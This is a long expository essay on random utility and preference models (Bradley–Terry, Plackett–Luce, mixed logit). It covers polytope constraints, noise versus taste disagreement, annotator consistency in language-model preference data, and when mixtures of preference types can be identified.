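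The best-known faces of the polytope are the triangle inequalities. For any three options,

p(x ≻ y) + p(y ≻ z) + p(z ≻ x) ≤ 2.

This holds because an ordering can agree with at most two of the three comparisons around a loop, so the average number of agreements across orderings is also at most 2. If 70% of choices favoured a over b, 70% favoured b over c and 70% favoured c over a, these shares would sum to 2.1, and no Bradley–Terry mixture could have produced the data, however many types it had.

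The three-group population's sum is 1.987 at β = 10 and reaches the boundary of 2 in the limit. Everyone must then agree with exactly two of the three comparisons, so the only possible orderings are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Because each win rate is 2/3, each ordering must have a share of one third. Pooled win rates usually leave the distribution over orderings undetermined, but here they determine it, provided the choices are known to contain no noise.

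For up to five options, the triangle inequalities describe the polytope completely when combined with the requirements that every rate lies between 0 and 1 and that p(x ≻ y) + p(y ≻ x) = 1. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* reports that these conditions are insufficient for six or more options. Win rates for six options can therefore satisfy every triangle inequality even though no mixture can produce them.

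Mathematicians have found many more families of inequalities, but no complete list that works for every n. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) mentions doubts that a manageable list exists, because the linear ordering problem is NP-hard. That problem is to find the ordering that agrees best with a given set of weights on the pairs, and computer scientists know of no method that solves every large case quickly. For six options, an analyst can skip the inequalities and use a linear-programming solver to check whether some weighting of the 720 orderings gives the observed rates. Fifteen options have more than a trillion orderings, too many to list in practice.

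### When features determine utility

So far each type could have any utilities. When a model computes utilities from the features of the options, as random coefficients logit does, the features may rule out some orderings.

McFadden and Train proved the best-known approximation theorem for this setting. Suppose people choose the option with the highest utility, where utility is a bounded continuous function of the option's observed attributes, the person's observed characteristics, and unobserved influences on both. Suppose that attributes and characteristics stay within closed, bounded ranges, that options in a choice set remain distinguishable, and that ties have probability zero. Then for any positive tolerance, some mixed logit model has choice probabilities within that tolerance of the true ones for every permitted choice set and every kind of person.

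Their proof relies on the deterministic limit. They approximate the true utility function by a polynomial, add Gumbel errors to turn the model into a logit, and shrink the errors until they hardly affect any choice. All the variation in the original model becomes variation in the polynomial's coefficients across people. The condition about ties makes sense because even a tiny error will break a tie, and could break it differently from the original model.

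McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem gives little practical guidance, since it does not specify how many polynomial terms to use or which distribution of coefficients to try. They also point out that if a noise-free version of the fitted model is exactly right, the fit keeps improving as β grows, so the best estimate of β is infinite. They consider this rare because any model used in practice will miss something about the true utilities, and the estimated noise accounts for what is missing.

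The theorem depends on being free to add polynomial terms. With a fixed list of features, some distributions over orderings may be unreachable. Suppose three coffees cost 1, 2 and 3 dollars and a person's utility is α times the price, where α varies between people and may have either sign. Nobody has the middle coffee as their unique favourite. With β = 1, the probability of choosing it from all three is 1/(e^(−α) + 1 + e^α), which is at most 1/3. Averaging over people also gives at most 1/3, so no mixture can describe a population that mostly buys the middle coffee.

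Chang and colleagues showed that, for a fixed set of options, the model can approximate every distribution over orderings if and only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent. That is, no option's features are a weighted average of the others' features, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. Their result allows any distribution of coefficients and requires the approximation to work for all pairs and triples at once. With n options there must be at least n − 1 features, and if there are, almost any feature values satisfy the condition. The coffees don't meet it because the middle price is the average of the other two, but they do if the squared price is added as a second feature.

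If no single type can come close to a given ordering, no mixture of types can come close to a population in which everyone has that ordering. Such a population is a corner of the set of possible populations, and a weighted average can approach a corner only if nearly all of its weight is on components that approach it themselves.

A common remedy is to give each option its own bonus, the same for everyone, to represent qualities the analyst hasn't measured. A large bonus can make the middle coffee everyone's favourite, but no set of bonuses can make it the favourite of half the population and the least favourite of the other half. This is because the difference between its utility and the average of the other two depends only on the bonuses, so it is the same for everyone. Chang and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the features rule out an ordering, no mixture with such bonuses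 can approximate a population divided between that ordering and its reverse. The result also holds when the errors are normal rather than Gumbel.

Jay Lu and Kota Saito studied the case where features vary continuously, rather than the options forming a fixed list. According to Chang and colleagues, Lu and Saito showed that mixed logit models whose utilities are polynomials up to some degree can approximate a continuous noise-free population if and only if its utilities are polynomials up to the same degree. Among these populations, linear models can therefore approximate only the linear ones. Analysts can always raise the degree, but Sandomirskiy and colleagues warn that extra terms make the distribution of tastes harder to identify.

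These restrictions can be severe in ordinary data. Chang and colleagues took four DVDs from a sales dataset and described each by its price per disc and its number of helpful review votes. Two features are too few for four options, so linear mixtures could not reach 12 of the 24 orderings. On a scale where the largest possible error is about 1.41, the best linear mixture missed these orderings by between 0.39 and 0.69. When they added the squares and the product of the two features, the errors fell to zero.

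The missing orderings affect predictions of what customers will do when a product is withdrawn. Without the constant bonuses, the linear model allows at most 11% of all customers to switch from the second DVD to the fourth when the second is withdrawn. Chang and colleagues imagine a shop with the same structure, in which the fourth option is to buy nothing and a quarter of the customers would buy the second product or nothing. A manager relying on the linear model might withdraw that product because they expect most of its buyers to choose something else, but all of its buyers would leave.

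## Can noise within people be told apart from disagreement between them?

Suppose half of all choices between tea and coffee go to tea. Everyone may be indifferent and choosing at random, or half the population may always choose tea and the other half coffee. If each person chooses only once, the two populations produce the same data, however many people take part. But if a canteen served only tea, nobody in the indifferent population would be worse off, while half of the divided population would go without the drink they want. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person therefore gives no way to favour an option with broad, mild support over a polarising one.

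Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that some people picked a side only because the form didn't let them answer "neither" or "I can't compare these", as they might have otherwise. If they pick by tossing a coin, their choices look just like those of indifferent people. Anonymous comparisons can put an upper limit on how common such people are, but can't show the actual share. If tea wins 90% of choices against coffee, anywhere from 0 to 20% of the answers could be coin tosses, since half of the tosses go to coffee and coffee won only 10%.

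### Noise that people keep

The ambiguity arises because the random utility model, V(x) = u(x) + ε_x, does not specify how long an error lasts. On the usual reading, each person draws new errors at every choice, but each person could instead draw their errors once and keep them for life. V(x) is then how much that person values x, they always choose the option they value more, and the errors are lasting differences in taste between people. A randomly picked person's choice has the same probability on either reading, because V has the same distribution.

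Economists often interpret the error in a choice model as disagreement between people. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) note in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* that the error can stand for differences in how much people like product qualities that the researcher hasn't measured.

Full rankings don't help if each person gives only one. With weights 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and milk, the Plackett–Luce model gives these probabilities:

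| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, milk | 1/3 |
| Coffee, tea, milk | 1/4 |
| Tea, milk, coffee | 1/6 |
| Milk, tea, coffee | 1/10 |
| Coffee, milk, tea | 1/12 |
| Milk, coffee, tea | 1/15 |

If each person gives only one ranking, no number of people is enough to tell noise within people from disagreement between them, because each ranking contains only one draw of a person's noise. The rankings in the table could come from a population where everyone has the same mild preferences and a lot of noise. They could also come from one where nobody ever wavers, with a third of people always ranking tea first, coffee second and milk last, a quarter always ranking coffee first and milk last, and so on for the other rankings.

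The same relabelling works within each type of a mixture, so every Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce mixture has a noise-free counterpart that produces the same data. The counterpart replaces noise within people with disagreement between them. It differs from the deterministic limit, since raising β removes noise and changes the data.

The reverse does not always hold, because a population of consistent people may produce choice rates that no single set of shared utilities can match. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in 61%. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first two rates predicts 88% for the third. Consistent people with different tastes reproduce all three rates exactly if, for example, 58% rank KitKat > M&M's > Fruit Snacks,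 23% rank Fruit Snacks > KitKat > M&M's, 16% rank Fruit Snacks > M&M's > KitKat, and 3% rank KitKat > Fruit Snacks > M&M's.

Even here, a different form of noise could explain all of the choices. Perhaps everyone prefers KitKat to Fruit Snacks but finds chocolate hard to compare with fruit, and so makes more mistakes on that pair. Pooled win rates rule out one explanation only in some cases. Rates of 0.9 for a over b, 0.9 for b over c and 0.6 for a over c break the triangle inequality, so no Bradley–Terry mixture can produce them, but one person who finds a and c hard to compare can. Conversely, differences in taste can produce a majority cycle, but a single ordering with noise can't, however hard some of the comparisons are. Si tested both explanations on the snack data and on an image-similarity experiment, and found that differences between people accounted for the pooled choices better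 than difficulty did. This makes disagreement a sufficient explanation, but it doesn't show that the individuals were free of noise.

Pooled rates don't even show that individuals have orderings. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) constructed two sets of 100 responses to the same three pairs, with virtually the same win rates. In one set, about a third of the responses follow each of three rotated orderings, as in the majority cycle of the previous section. In the other, every response is circular; 66 have a over b, b over c and c over a, and 34 have the reverse.

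### Asking the same person twice

Two choices by the same person can separate populations that one choice can't. Let p be the probability that a given person chooses x over y. If we ask twice and their noise is fresh each time, they choose x both times with probability p² and y both times with probability (1 − p)². Averaged over the population, the rate at which people agree with themselves is

E[p² + (1 − p)²].

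Among indifferent people this is 50%, and among people who never waver it is 100%.

| Population | Pooled win rate | Same person agrees with themselves | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two camps, each choosing its favourite 88% of the time | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| Two camps that never waver | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The keen and indifferent halves, tea against coffee | 69% | 64.5% | 57.3% |

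The last column comes from the same formula with the pooled win rate in place of p. Expanding the squares and subtracting gives

agreement with oneself − agreement with another person = 2 Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across people. The gap is zero exactly when everyone has the same p, and then all of the conflict between answers is noise. Saravanan and colleagues prove this result in slightly different notation. They also show that repeats cannot reveal how many people had no answer to give, since a forced coin toss looks like indifference on the second asking too. For that, the form has to offer a way to abstain.

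The two questions can be about different pairs. Suppose people with the Plackett–Luce weights above compare tea with coffee, coffee with milk, and milk with tea, with independent noise in each comparison. They will choose in a circle (for example, tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and milk over tea) 20% of the time, while people in the noise-free twin never will.

Different populations can still look the same when each person is asked twice. Suppose half a population is indifferent, a quarter always chooses tea and a quarter always chooses coffee. In a second population, half choose tea 85.4% of the time and the other half choose coffee 85.4% of the time. Both populations have a pooled win rate of 50%, and on average people in both give the same answer twice 75% of the time. Asking a third time doesn't distinguish them either. Asking a fourth time does, but only slightly. In the first population,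 56% give the same answer all four times, compared with 53% in the second. In general, n choices per person between the same two options determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p. The next section discusses how far this goes towards recovering a fixed number of types.

Psychologists often separate noise from disagreement by making an assumption about errors. In Birnbaum's true-and-error model, each person has a true preference and reports the wrong one with probability e, which is the same for everyone facing that pair. A person asked twice then gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), whatever the split in true preferences. If 32% of answers change on repetition, e is 0.2. If the pooled win rate is 62%, the true split must be 70 to 30, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. In Bradley–Terry terms, a common e means that everyone's utility gap for the pair has the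 same size and only its sign differs. Two answers per person can't test this strong assumption, because any mixture with independent noise in each answer predicts that people will choose tea then coffee exactly as often as coffee then tea.

The result of the repeat test also depends on when the question is asked again. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more consistent than they are, while people whose tastes change in between will look noisier. For example, a mood that lasts an afternoon counts as taste if both questions come that afternoon, but as noise if the second comes a week later. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, model true preferences that fluctuate over time, with random errors added. Birnbaum had earlier argued that answers within one block of questions depend on each other, as they would if a person kept the same preferences throughout the block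 and made independent errors.

### When some people are noisier than others

So far "noise" has meant a choice probability away from 0 and 1. Such a probability can arise because a person barely cares or because they choose carelessly. Even with unlimited repeats, we can't tell which, because choices determine only the product of the utility gap and the person's inverse temperature, β_i. The "indifferent" half of the tea-drinking population might have the same tastes as the keen half but a β_i of zero. Everyone would then agree about drinks and differ only in how carefully they choose.

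Econometricians call differences in β_i between people "scale heterogeneity", and they have argued over whether data can separate it from differences in taste. Both sides use models in which each person has their own weights for attributes such as price and travel time. A higher β_i multiplies all of a person's weights by the same factor, while a difference in taste can change one weight without changing the others. This suggests that data might reveal how much of the variation is shared across weights.

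Fiebig and colleagues, whose article appeared in final form in 2010, built a model for this purpose. Person i's weights are

β_i w + [γ + (1 − γ)β_i] h_i,

where w is the vector of average weights and h_i is the person's own deviation from it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far β_i also scales the deviation. They assumed that β_i has a log-normal distribution with mean 1 and that the deviations are normal. They then fitted several models to ten datasets, covering medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Two criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured a model with varying β_i over an ordinary mixed logit with normal weights in all ten. The new model could describe people who decide almost entirely on one attribute as well as people who choose nearly at random.

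In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), Hess and Rose answered no. An ordinary mixed logit that allows correlated weights already lets all of a person's weights be large or small together. Multiplying normal weights by a log-normal factor makes their distribution more flexible, so the model may fit better even if people don't differ in noisiness.

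Hess and Rose demonstrated this with 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between two routes described by travel time and cost. When the weights were normally distributed and could be correlated, adding a separate β_i improved the log-likelihood by 307 units, a large gain for one parameter. They then made the weights log-normal. A product of log-normal variables is itself log-normal, so a separate β_i could no longer change the shape of the distribution. The gain fell to 3 units, which they attribute to simulation error.

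I think this settles the question of identifiability in favour of Hess and Rose.

Fiebig and colleagues themselves noted that a difference in scale cannot be distinguished in the data from a proportional change in all the weights. In simulations, their method's average estimate of the spread of β_i was 0.891, against a true value of 0.890. But the simulated people had log-normal β_i and normal deviations, as the method assumes, and with real people nobody knows the shapes of these distributions in advance. The finding that normal distributions describe tastes poorly in these datasets still holds.

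Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, illustrate the difficulty with appliance purchases. People who like incentives of any kind may respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing, while people who dislike borrowing may want rebates but not financing. Differences in β_i would also affect the correlation between the weights on rebates and financing. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all three effects, and the choices don't show how much each contributed.

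Hess and Rose suggest using other information, such as characteristics of the respondent or the task that might explain noisiness, or separate measures of how engaged people were with the survey. The analyst must then assume that this information reflects noise and not taste.

### How often people agree with themselves and with others

Few studies of language-model outputs have the same person judge the same pair twice, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one that did. Ten participants compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then returned three days later to judge 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% where they had first called one answer much better and fell to 59% where they had called it slightly better. If everyone had the same error rate on every pair, 68% would mean that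 they picked the answer they liked less one time in five. The sample is small, though, and the difference between 74% and 59% could easily be chance. An answer of "about the same" on their return also counted as a change, so a forced choice would probably have given a figure somewhat higher than 68%.

Figures for agreement between people are much easier to find. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% on pairs of answers to 300 prompts. The 71% can't be compared directly with the 68% for people's agreement with themselves, because the studies used different people and different material. On the same pairs, with stable preferences and fresh noise,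 people can't agree with others more often than with themselves, because the difference between the two rates is 2 Var(p), which can't be negative.

The study of research reports treats the 71.4% rate of agreement between experts as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels, and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. Neither conclusion follows without repeat judgments. A model that always predicts the majority's choice matches a random expert with probability max(p, 1 − p), where p is now the pooled win rate for the pair. This probability is never lower than the rate at which two experts agree, and with 71.4% agreement it could average as much as 83%. If the experts disagree because each applies firm but different standards, a model that knows which expert is judging could in principle do better still.

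Two studies of ratings suggest that people can be more consistent with themselves than the disagreement between them would imply. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two model outputs were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was modest. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. But when annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every new rating fell within one point of the old one. This suggests lasting differences between annotators, though "within one point" is a loose standard on a five-point scale, and α and the repeat ratings measure consistency too differently for one to be subtracted from the other.

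The other study, *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), measured self-agreement with Cohen's κ, which also corrects for chance. For overall quality, κ was 0.72 for the Italian annotator and 0.80 for the German one. For one type of error, missing context, it was only 0.04. The same person can evidently be reliable on one question and close to random on another, so a single β per person may be too simple.

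Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, they found 683 cases in which an annotator had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, 17% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers reflect no preference, and that modelling them as noise wrongly treats them as weak evidence of one. They also warn that consistency checks miss differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting,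 both may answer consistently, and their disagreement will be counted as a difference in preference.

Some developers might repeat comparisons to check whether annotators are making an effort, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a careful annotator who finds two answers equally good will contradict themselves half the time. The check is fairer on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

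Dropping inconsistent annotators can also change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave average harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

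## Can the types be recovered from the data?

Suppose a population contains a few types, each choosing by its own Bradley–Terry model, and an analyst wants to find each type's utilities and share of the population. Fixing the number of types and the form of the noise rules out the noise-free counterparts from the previous section. Two different sets of types may still produce the same data, depending on the number of options, the number of types, and how many questions each person answers.

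We set β to 1 and let the utilities absorb it, which keeps the formulas short. We treat two solutions as the same if they differ only in which type is called "type 1".

### Counting win rates and unknowns

Anonymous comparisons of n options give n(n − 1)/2 pooled win rates, one for each pair. A mixture of k types has n − 1 free utilities per type, because we can set one option's utility to zero, and k − 1 free shares, because the shares sum to 1. The total is k(n − 1) + (k − 1) = kn − 1 unknowns.

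| Options | Win rates | Unknowns with two types | Unknowns with three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

With two types and four options, there are six win rates but seven unknowns, so in general a curve of parameter values fits the same data. Recovering two types therefore requires at least five options. By the same count, recovering k types requires at least 2k + 1 options, which gives exactly one more win rate than unknowns.

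Having enough equations is necessary but doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because nonlinear equations can have several, as x² = 4 does. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues settled the open question of uniqueness for two types. They proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is generically identifiable when there are at least five options, even if the shares are unknown. This means that, outside a set of parameter values of measure zero, only one pair of types, in one proportion, fits the pooled win rates.

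### How the proof works

The proof starts by multiplying out the denominators, which turns the equations into polynomials in the unknown weights and share. A polynomial system usually has the same number of solutions for almost all values of its coefficients if we count complex solutions too, so it is enough to count the solutions at one well-chosen point.

For five options, Zhang and colleagues chose weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one type and 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2 for the other, with the first type making up 30% of the population. The algebra program Magma found exactly two solutions, the true one and its copy with the types' names swapped.

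Checking a single point can give the wrong answer about the others. Zhang and colleagues give the example (1 − tx)x = 0, to be solved for x. At t = 0 the only solution is x = 0. Every other t has a second solution, x = 1/t, which is missing at t = 0 because it goes to infinity as t approaches 0. Checking only t = 0 would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the solution is usually unique. To avoid such points, they compute a Gröbner basis, a standard simplified form of a polynomial system, and check that none of its coefficients is zero at the chosen point.

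The result extends to more options by induction. Once the types' weights for the first n − 1 options are known, adding another option introduces two unknown weights and n − 1 new win rates. After clearing denominators, each new win rate gives an equation that is linear in the two new weights and their product. Together, these equations almost always have a single solution.

The theorem covers only two types. Zhang and colleagues say their method could in principle handle more, but they leave that case to future work.

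### Exceptions and near-exceptions

One case in the set of measure zero involves two populations choosing among five drinks. Everyone gives milk, water and juice a utility of 0. The first population is split over hot drinks in general. Half of the people give tea and coffee a utility of 2 each, and the other half give them −2 each. The second is split evenly between tea drinkers, who give tea 2 and coffee −2, and coffee drinkers, who do the reverse.

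In each population, the two halves have opposite utility gaps for every pair, so every pooled win rate is one half. The same happens whenever two equally common types have exactly opposite utilities.

A real population will almost never be an exact exception, but it may be close to one. Suppose the shares in both populations change from 50–50 to 51–49, with the larger share going to the half that likes tea. The pooled win rates now differ, but by at most 1.5 percentage points. The largest difference is in coffee against milk, which coffee wins 50.8% of the time in the first population and 49.2% in the second. A difference of this size equals two standard errors only after more than 4,000 comparisons of that one pair.

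Asking each person two questions makes the problem easy. In the first population, 40% of people choose both tea over milk and coffee over milk, compared with about 10% in the second. A few dozen people would be enough to tell these populations apart.

### The number of types is an assumption

The theorem guarantees that the solution is unique among mixtures of two types. If the analyst allows any number of types, a finite set of win rates never determines the population.

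If a population has more than n(n − 1)/2 + 1 types, their shares can change without changing the data. The new shares must sum to 1 and reproduce every win rate, which gives n(n − 1)/2 + 1 linear equations. There are more shares than equations, so the equations have other solutions, and those close enough to the original shares keep every share positive. A continuous spread of tastes allows even more such changes. Full rankings don't solve the problem either. There are only n! possible rankings of n options, so the same argument applies once there are more than n! types.

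Pooled win rates also cannot show that a population has only two types. As we saw earlier, mixtures of types close to fixed orderings can reproduce any win rates in the interior of the linear ordering polytope, including those of a two-type population. But win rates can sometimes rule out a two-type population. With five options, the possible win rates fill a ten-dimensional region, while two-type mixtures cover at most a nine-dimensional surface inside it, so most sets of win rates do not fit two types exactly.

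### Full rankings

A full ranking links many choices by the same person, so recovering the types should take fewer options. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that four options are enough for two types. The types are identifiable in the strict sense, with no exceptional cases, as long as they differ and both have positive shares, so even two halves of a population with exactly opposite preferences can be recovered.

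Three options are not enough, as these two populations show. The entries are Plackett–Luce weights.

| | Share | Tea | Coffee | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second population | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both populations rank tea first 52% of the time, second 29.3% and last 18.7%. Coffee and milk are interchangeable for everyone, so each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other. Everyone in the first population likes tea best, while a fifth of the second likes it least, but an analyst could not work out from the rankings which population they came from, however many were collected.

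The example comes from a general construction by Zhao and colleagues, who proved that k types are not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer options. They consider types that give every option except one the same weight. With 2k − 1 options, such a type is fully described by a list of 2k − 1 numbers, which record how often the special option lands in each place. Any 2k such lists are linearly dependent, so they can be multiplied by coefficients, not all zero, and added to give zero. Zhao and colleagues showed that exactly k of the coefficients are positive and k are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation and rescaling gives two different mixtures of k types with the same distribution of rankings.

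This theorem shows that exceptions exist, but they may be rare. For n options, where n is at least six, Zhao and colleagues proved that k types are generically identifiable whenever k is at most ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. With ten options, this result covers up to 4! = 24 types, although exceptions exist from six types upwards. The proof divides the options into groups. Given a person's type, their ranking within one group is independent of their ranking within another, so a single long ranking works like several separate measurements of the same person.

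These bounds matter when someone interprets the fitted types as real groups. In 2008, Isobel Claire Gormley and Thomas Brendan Murphy fitted four types to ballots from an Irish election with five candidates and described the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues point out that four types are not identifiable with five options, and that their generic result covers only six or more options. A quite different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well. Zhao and colleagues did not show that one does, but they argue that interpreting the types as blocs requires justifying that the fitted types are unique.

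### Choices from sets of three or more

People may be unwilling to rank ten options but happy to pick a favourite from three, and these choices can be informative even when anonymous. The earlier population, whose two halves have exactly opposite preferences, looks indifferent in every pairwise comparison. But when its members choose from all three drinks, only 12% pick coffee, whereas a third of indifferent people would.

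We can see where the extra information comes from by expanding the choice probabilities for small utility gaps. For a pair with gap t, the pooled win rate is

½ + E[t]/4 − E[t³]/48 + …,

which contains only odd powers of t. If half the population has a gap of t and the other half has a gap of −t, every term after the first cancels. For three options, let δ_i be a person's utility for option i minus their average utility for the three. The share of people who choose option i is approximately

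⅓ (1 + E[δ_i] + ½(E[δ_i²] − m)),

where m is the average of E[δ²] over the three options. Squares do not cancel between people with opposite tastes. An option that some people love and others hate therefore gets more choices than one that everyone finds acceptable, even if the two tie as a pair.

In 2018, Flavio Chierichetti, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins used choices from pairs and triples together to identify two equally common types. Wenpin Tang extended the result in 2020 to two types with any known shares. According to Zhang and colleagues, both proofs reduce the problem to finding the common roots of quartic equations in one unknown. Zhang and colleagues needed more general tools for pairs alone because pairs give too few equations of the right form. They also showed that choices from triples alone generically identify two types when there are at least four options, even if the shares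 are unknown.

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, looked for combinations of data that always identify the types. Choices from sets of two, three and four options are enough for two types. Pairwise comparisons are also enough when combined with rankings of each person's top two options, but not when combined with only their single favourite from the full set. More generally, k types are not identifiable from rankings of the top l₁ options combined with rankings of sets of up to l₂ options if l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2k − 1.

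Zhao and Xia also reduced the number of probabilities to estimate. They report that Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins needed on the order of n² randomly chosen probabilities, but that on the order of n can be enough if they are chosen carefully.

Larger choice sets don't always make up for not knowing which choices came from the same person. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives an example in which each person has a fixed ordering of four drinks. Half of one population ranks tea, coffee, milk, water, and the other half ranks coffee, tea, water, milk. Half of a second population ranks coffee, tea, milk, water, and the other half ranks tea, coffee, water, milk. If people rank only three of the drinks, the two populations give the same answers equally often, whichever three are chosen. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer tea to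 coffee also prefer milk to water, which can be seen by having the same person compare tea with coffee and milk with water.

### Linked comparisons and tensors

Oh and Shah also developed a method for data where each person answers several comparisons. Record each answer as +1 or −1, depending on which option wins. For each type a, let P_a be the list of its average scores, one for every pair in the survey. An average score is twice the type's win rate minus 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. If q_a is the type's share of the population, the average score for each pair is given by

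Σ_a q_a P_a.

Given a person's type, their answers to different pairs are independent. The averages of products of two answers and of three answers are therefore

Σ_a q_a P_a ⊗ P_a and Σ_a q_a P_a ⊗ P_a ⊗ P_a,

where ⊗ means forming a table of all the products. The first table is a matrix, and the second is a three-dimensional array called a tensor.

The matrix alone does not determine the types. If two types are equally common, replacing P₁ and P₂ with (P₁ + P₂)/√2 and (P₁ − P₂)/√2 leaves the matrix unchanged. The average scores help, but a small group far from the average can produce the same averages and matrix as two equal groups closer to it. When the lists P_a are linearly independent, the tensor determines the types, because it can be split into a sum of this form in only one way. The method splits the tensor to get each type's win rates, then fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to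 each type.

Linear independence excludes some simple populations. Two types with exactly opposite utilities fail the condition because one type's list is the negative of the other's. The keen and indifferent halves of the tea-drinking population also fail, because an indifferent person's average scores are all zero. The condition guarantees that the method works, but types can be identifiable even when the condition fails.

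Oh and Shah add two more conditions. The compared pairs must connect all the options well, and the differences between types must be spread over many pairs.

In return, they get a guarantee for finite samples, which most of the theorems above do not provide. For r sufficiently different types of similar size, the method needs a number of people that grows like

r^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴.

Going from 500 to 1,000 options, for example, multiplies this expression by about 12, because n³ grows eightfold and (log n)⁴ grows by about half. The guarantee also requires r to be much smaller than n^(2/7). For five types, n must therefore be much larger than about 280. Zhao and colleagues' theorem for full rankings covers five types with only eight options. A population can thus be identifiable in principle even when no known method is guaranteed to recover it from a reasonable amount of data.

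Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed. Oh and Shah work through an example with two equally common types and random weights between 1 and 2, where each of the n options appears in about d of the compared pairs. The number of people needed grows like n³d³ log n if each person answers a fixed number of comparisons, but only like n²d² log n if each person answers a fixed fraction of all the pairs in the survey, which is a number proportional to nd.

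### How few questions are enough?

So far each option has had its own free utility, and the number of types has been small. But language-model developers face a practically unlimited number of possible responses, and tastes may vary continuously. Instead of limiting the number of types, researchers have recently made assumptions about how utilities depend on an option's features, or about how they vary together. They then look for the shortest questionnaire that determines the whole distribution of tastes.

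Three papers give the main results. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies random utilities that may be correlated across options.

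| | Main assumptions | Not enough | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Bradley–Terry or logit choices; any distribution of feature weights; features vary sufficiently | One comparison per person | One choice from three per person |
| Ge and colleagues | Choices without noise; everyone's vector of feature weights has length 1; comparisons are available in every direction | One comparison per person | Two comparisons per person |
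| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Correlated random utilities | Pairwise comparisons | Choices of the best of three |

The negative result of Chidambaram and colleagues has a one-line proof. Let θ be a vector of feature weights and q the difference between two options' features. If half the population has weights θ and the other half has −θ, the pooled win rate is

½σ(θ·q) + ½σ(−θ·q) = ½

for every q. The data are the same for every θ, so they cannot reveal which θ is the true one. For the positive result, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem from econometrics by Jeremy Fox and co-authors about the random coefficients logit model.

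They also say that binary comparisons fail no matter what finite number of them each person answers. But their proof covers only one comparison per person, and the result of Ge and colleagues suggests the opposite.

The two-feature case shows why a second comparison helps. Each person's taste is a point on a circle, and without noise they choose x over y exactly when their taste lies within 90 degrees of q. From one comparison per person, we can therefore learn the share of people in any half-circle. Turning the half-circle slightly adds people at one end and removes people at the other. From the change in its share, we can learn how much more common one taste is than its opposite, but not how common either is alone.

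Two comparisons show what share of people lie in the overlap of two half-circles. If the half-circles face nearly opposite directions, the overlap is a narrow wedge. We can measure how common each taste is by moving the wedge around the circle.

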